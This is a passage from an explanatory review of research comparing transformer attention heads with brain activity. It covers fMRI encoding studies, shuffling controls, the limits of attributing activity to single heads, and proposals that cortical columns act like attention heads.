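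The gradient by layer was weaker in BERT. A head's layer had a correlation of 0.26 with the main pattern. Its strongest correlations were with the ninth and fifth patterns (0.45 and 0.40), but the third to ninth patterns together account for only about 3% of the variance. These linear correlations may understate the relationship, because the early and late layers were close together and the middle layers were apart from them.

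Kumar and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its direct object, from each head's output. They then tested whether the heads whose output made a relation easier to detect were also better at predicting activity in a given brain region. The link was fairly strong in the angular gyrus and the middle frontal gyrus, and almost absent in two medial prefrontal regions. In most of Broca's area, which neurologists have long associated with grammar, the link held only for the relation between a verb and a clause that completes it.

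Some heads may do better at both tasks because they carry more information than others. The differences between regions suggest that this is not the full explanation, although they were smaller in GPT-2. Kumar and colleagues found no one-to-one match between heads, grammatical relations and cortical areas.

### What happens when features are shuffled across heads

If any division of the model's features into groups of 64 produced the gradients, they would be weak evidence about heads. To test this, Kumar and colleagues shuffled the fitted coefficients across the heads within each layer and repeated the analysis with these "pseudo-heads".

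| | Real heads | Pseudo-heads |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the first two patterns | 92% | 17% |
| Strongest correlation with layer | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Strongest correlation with look-back distance | 0.65 | 0.26 |

In a related test, they shuffled the features themselves, and the link between detecting grammar and predicting brain activity almost disappeared, as it did in a BERT model with random, untrained weights.

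This is good evidence that the grouping into heads matters, but it does not show that the head is the right unit. If heads 1 and 2 worked as one unit and heads 3 and 4 as another, a region related to the first unit would have large coefficients for heads 1 and 2 and small ones for heads 3 and 4. Shuffling would give all four pseudo-heads similar totals and destroy the pattern, even though no single head was a complete unit. The result would be much the same if each head contained two units, because a real head keeps both intact and a pseudo-head does not. Kumar and colleagues compared heads only with random groups. Researchers could test these possibilities by comparing heads with the smaller or mixed units that transcoders and Lorsa produce.

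The features of one head also share an attention pattern. A head that averages over many earlier words produces output that changes slowly, and some brain regions respond to speech over longer periods than others. The look-back gradient might therefore come from matching slow signals with slow regions, regardless of what the head computes, and shuffling would destroy that match too.

### Why scores for single heads are fragile

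Kumar and colleagues fitted a single model with all 144 heads, then tested each head by keeping its coefficients and discarding the rest. A head's coefficients therefore depend on which other heads are in the model.

Suppose activity in a region follows a signal $s$. Head A carries $s+n$, where $n$ is unrelated to the brain, and head B carries only $n$. The best prediction is A minus B, so both heads get coefficients of the same size, although B contains nothing about the region. The principal component analysis, which uses the size of the coefficients, would treat the two heads as equally important. Testing each head alone would correctly give B a score of about zero. But if $s$ and $n$ have equal variance, head A would score only 0.71, because its prediction would still include $n$.

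Heads with the same information cause the opposite problem. The encoding model uses ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $X$ contains the features and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large coefficients. If two heads have identical outputs, the penalty is lowest when they share the work equally. Each then looks about half as important as it would without the other, much as ablation underestimates heads that have backups.

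With so little data, such overlaps are hard to avoid. With four delays, 144 heads supply 36,864 features, while one story lasted only 534 scans, about 356 of them available for fitting. Even without the delays, six heads have 384 features, so some combination of their outputs could generally match any other head exactly on those scans. The penalty selects one of many solutions. Testing on new data shows whether the whole model generalises, but not whether it attributes the activity to the right head. Adding listeners reduces the noise in the scans but doesn't separate the heads, because everyone hears the same words. More varied stories would do more to separate them.

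### Later work on heads and layers

Fitting each head separately avoids some of these problems. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) did this with 16 language models, using scans of six people who had read 243 short sentences. Parra also repeated the analysis with the models' position codes set to zero.

In models that process text only from left to right, the heads had low scores without position codes. Restoring the codes raised the scores a lot, but mainly in certain subsets of heads, which suggests that the match with brain activity is unevenly spread over heads, at least in some models. In models like BERT, which process text in both directions, scores also fell without the codes, though less sharply. However, a model trained with position codes was not trained on input without them, so its heads may score poorly when the codes are removed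 for reasons that have little to do with how the brain represents word order. Because each head was fitted separately, two heads with the same information will both score well even if only one resembles anything in the brain. Parra averaged the scores over all the language regions, so the results cannot confirm the regional gradients that Kumar and colleagues reported.

*Uncovering Brain-Like Hierarchical Patterns in Vision-Language Models through fMRI-Based Neural Encoding* (2025) divides heads further, treating each of a head's 64 dimensions as an artificial neuron. It uses the resulting 9,216 neurons in the image encoder of the model CLIP to predict activity in small volumes of the brain. Single dimensions are not obviously better units than whole heads. Rotating a head's queries and keys together changes every dimension but leaves the attention scores the same, so the attention formula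 gives no dimension a special role.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model's layers match stages of processing in the brain. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used brain scans of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Most pairs of layers in a multilingual BERT predicted activity in most brain regions about equally well. The model's embeddings did not consistently predict activity better than word vectors that stay the same in every context.

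This result differs less from that of Kumar and colleagues than Yang and colleagues suggest. Kumar and colleagues also found no clean hierarchy in the embeddings, only in the transformations, which Yang and colleagues did not test. Yang and colleagues also gave the model one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, so it had less context to use. By contrast, *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* found that the best layer varied between regions in line with a hierarchy of language processing, using electrodes in epilepsy patients, which record much faster than fMRI. It also tested embeddings, so the choice between embeddings and heads does not fully explain the disagreement.

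### Why prediction does not show a shared mechanism

A head's output can predict a brain region's activity if both vary with the same property of a story. Suppose a head tracks whether a passage is a quotation by attending to earlier words such as "she said", and a brain region responds to the change in the storyteller's voice when she quotes someone. The head's output would predict the region's activity well, although the head uses text and the region uses sound.

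Yang and colleagues' results contain a likely example of this. Their models received only text, yet the highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex. The embeddings probably predicted the sound of the words indirectly, through other properties that correlate with it.

fMRI is also too slow to show the operation that makes attention distinctive. A head compares individual words, but each scan covers several words and the blood response spreads over several seconds. Where a head attends also seems to predict brain activity less well than what it moves. Parra found that attention weights alone had much lower scores than the heads' outputs, especially in models that read in both directions. The match therefore seems to depend more on the information that heads gather than on how they select it.

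Controls with other models do not solve this problem. Three models trained on protein sequences instead of text scored at most 0.03 in Parra's tests, while the weakest language model scored 0.23. This shows that training on language matters, but two systems can learn the same facts about language through different computations. Kumar and colleagues accept the general point, writing that the transformations are "not positioned to serve as mechanistic models of cortical language processing".

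A stronger test would use stories written so that two heads make opposite predictions about the same region. Researchers could also check whether disrupting a region causes the same kinds of errors in people as removing the matching heads causes in the model.

### Could a cortical column work like attention?

Another approach starts from the brain's wiring. In *The neuroscience of transformers*, König and Negrello (2026) propose that a cortical column, a small vertical group of neurons that runs through the six cell layers (laminae) of the cortex, could do something like the work of a transformer block. They base this hypothesis on published anatomy and physiology and report no new experiments.

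| Part of a transformer | Proposed counterpart in the cortex |
|---|---|
| Token | a column |
| Value | the signal from lamina 4 to laminae 2 and 3 |
| Key | sideways connections between columns |
| Query | feedback from other areas, arriving in lamina 1 |
| Attention head | a group of neurons within a column |
| Feedforward block | further local processing in the column |

The match between query and key would take place in pyramidal neurons, whose long upper dendrites reach lamina 1. When feedback arrives there while other input arrives near the cell body, the neuron can respond much more strongly than to the two inputs separately. This effect would act roughly like multiplication, controlling how much of the value passes through.

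König and Negrello suggest that the sideways connections in early sensory areas work as a fixed attention matrix. Rapid synchronised activity would act as the gate by linking the columns whose signals should go together. This part of the proposal is uncertain because the evidence that the brain binds features by synchrony is disputed. It also lacks much of what distinguishes attention from older networks, because only the timing, not the weights, would depend on the input.

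The mapping is also weak because the values come from a different place. In a transformer, a head copies the value from the position it attends to into another position. In the proposed circuit, a column's values come from its own sensory input, and its neighbours supply the keys. The circuit therefore better describes how context could strengthen or weaken a column's own signal than how one column could fetch information from another.

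If groups of neurons in a cortical column act as heads, they should respond alike to simple stimuli and differently to complex ones, because they share sensory input but receive different context. Researchers could test this by recording many neurons in one column while an animal views single bars and then natural scenes. Equally similar responses to both would count against the idea. If the responses diverged for natural scenes, that would be only weak support, because any theory in which neighbouring neurons have different connections predicts the same thing.

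The proposal as a whole is harder to refute. König and Negrello do not require the cortex to compute an explicit attention matrix or to process information in a single pass, and they say that the hypothesis does not depend on any particular dendritic mechanism. If an experiment ruled out one kind of gate, the hypothesis could still hold with another.

Garavaglia and Giunti (2026), in *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads*, suggest instead that a whole group of columns in the posterior temporal language regions could form one head, though they call the existence of such groups an open empirical question. They place all of a model's heads in these regions and the remaining operations of each layer in the frontal language regions. For a model with $N$ layers, they count $N$ connections from the temporal to the frontal regions but only $N-1$ back, because the last layer's output goes straight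 to the prediction.

Garavaglia and Giunti therefore predict that the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres between the two areas, contains more fibres running from temporal to frontal regions than in the other direction. In a model with 12 layers the ratio would be 12 to 11, a difference of about 9%, and with 100 layers the difference would be about 1%. Anatomists would find such a small difference hard to measure, and many other theories could explain it. Existing fMRI studies of heads cannot distinguish between the two proposals either, because each parcel in Kumar and colleagues' analysis covers far more than one column.
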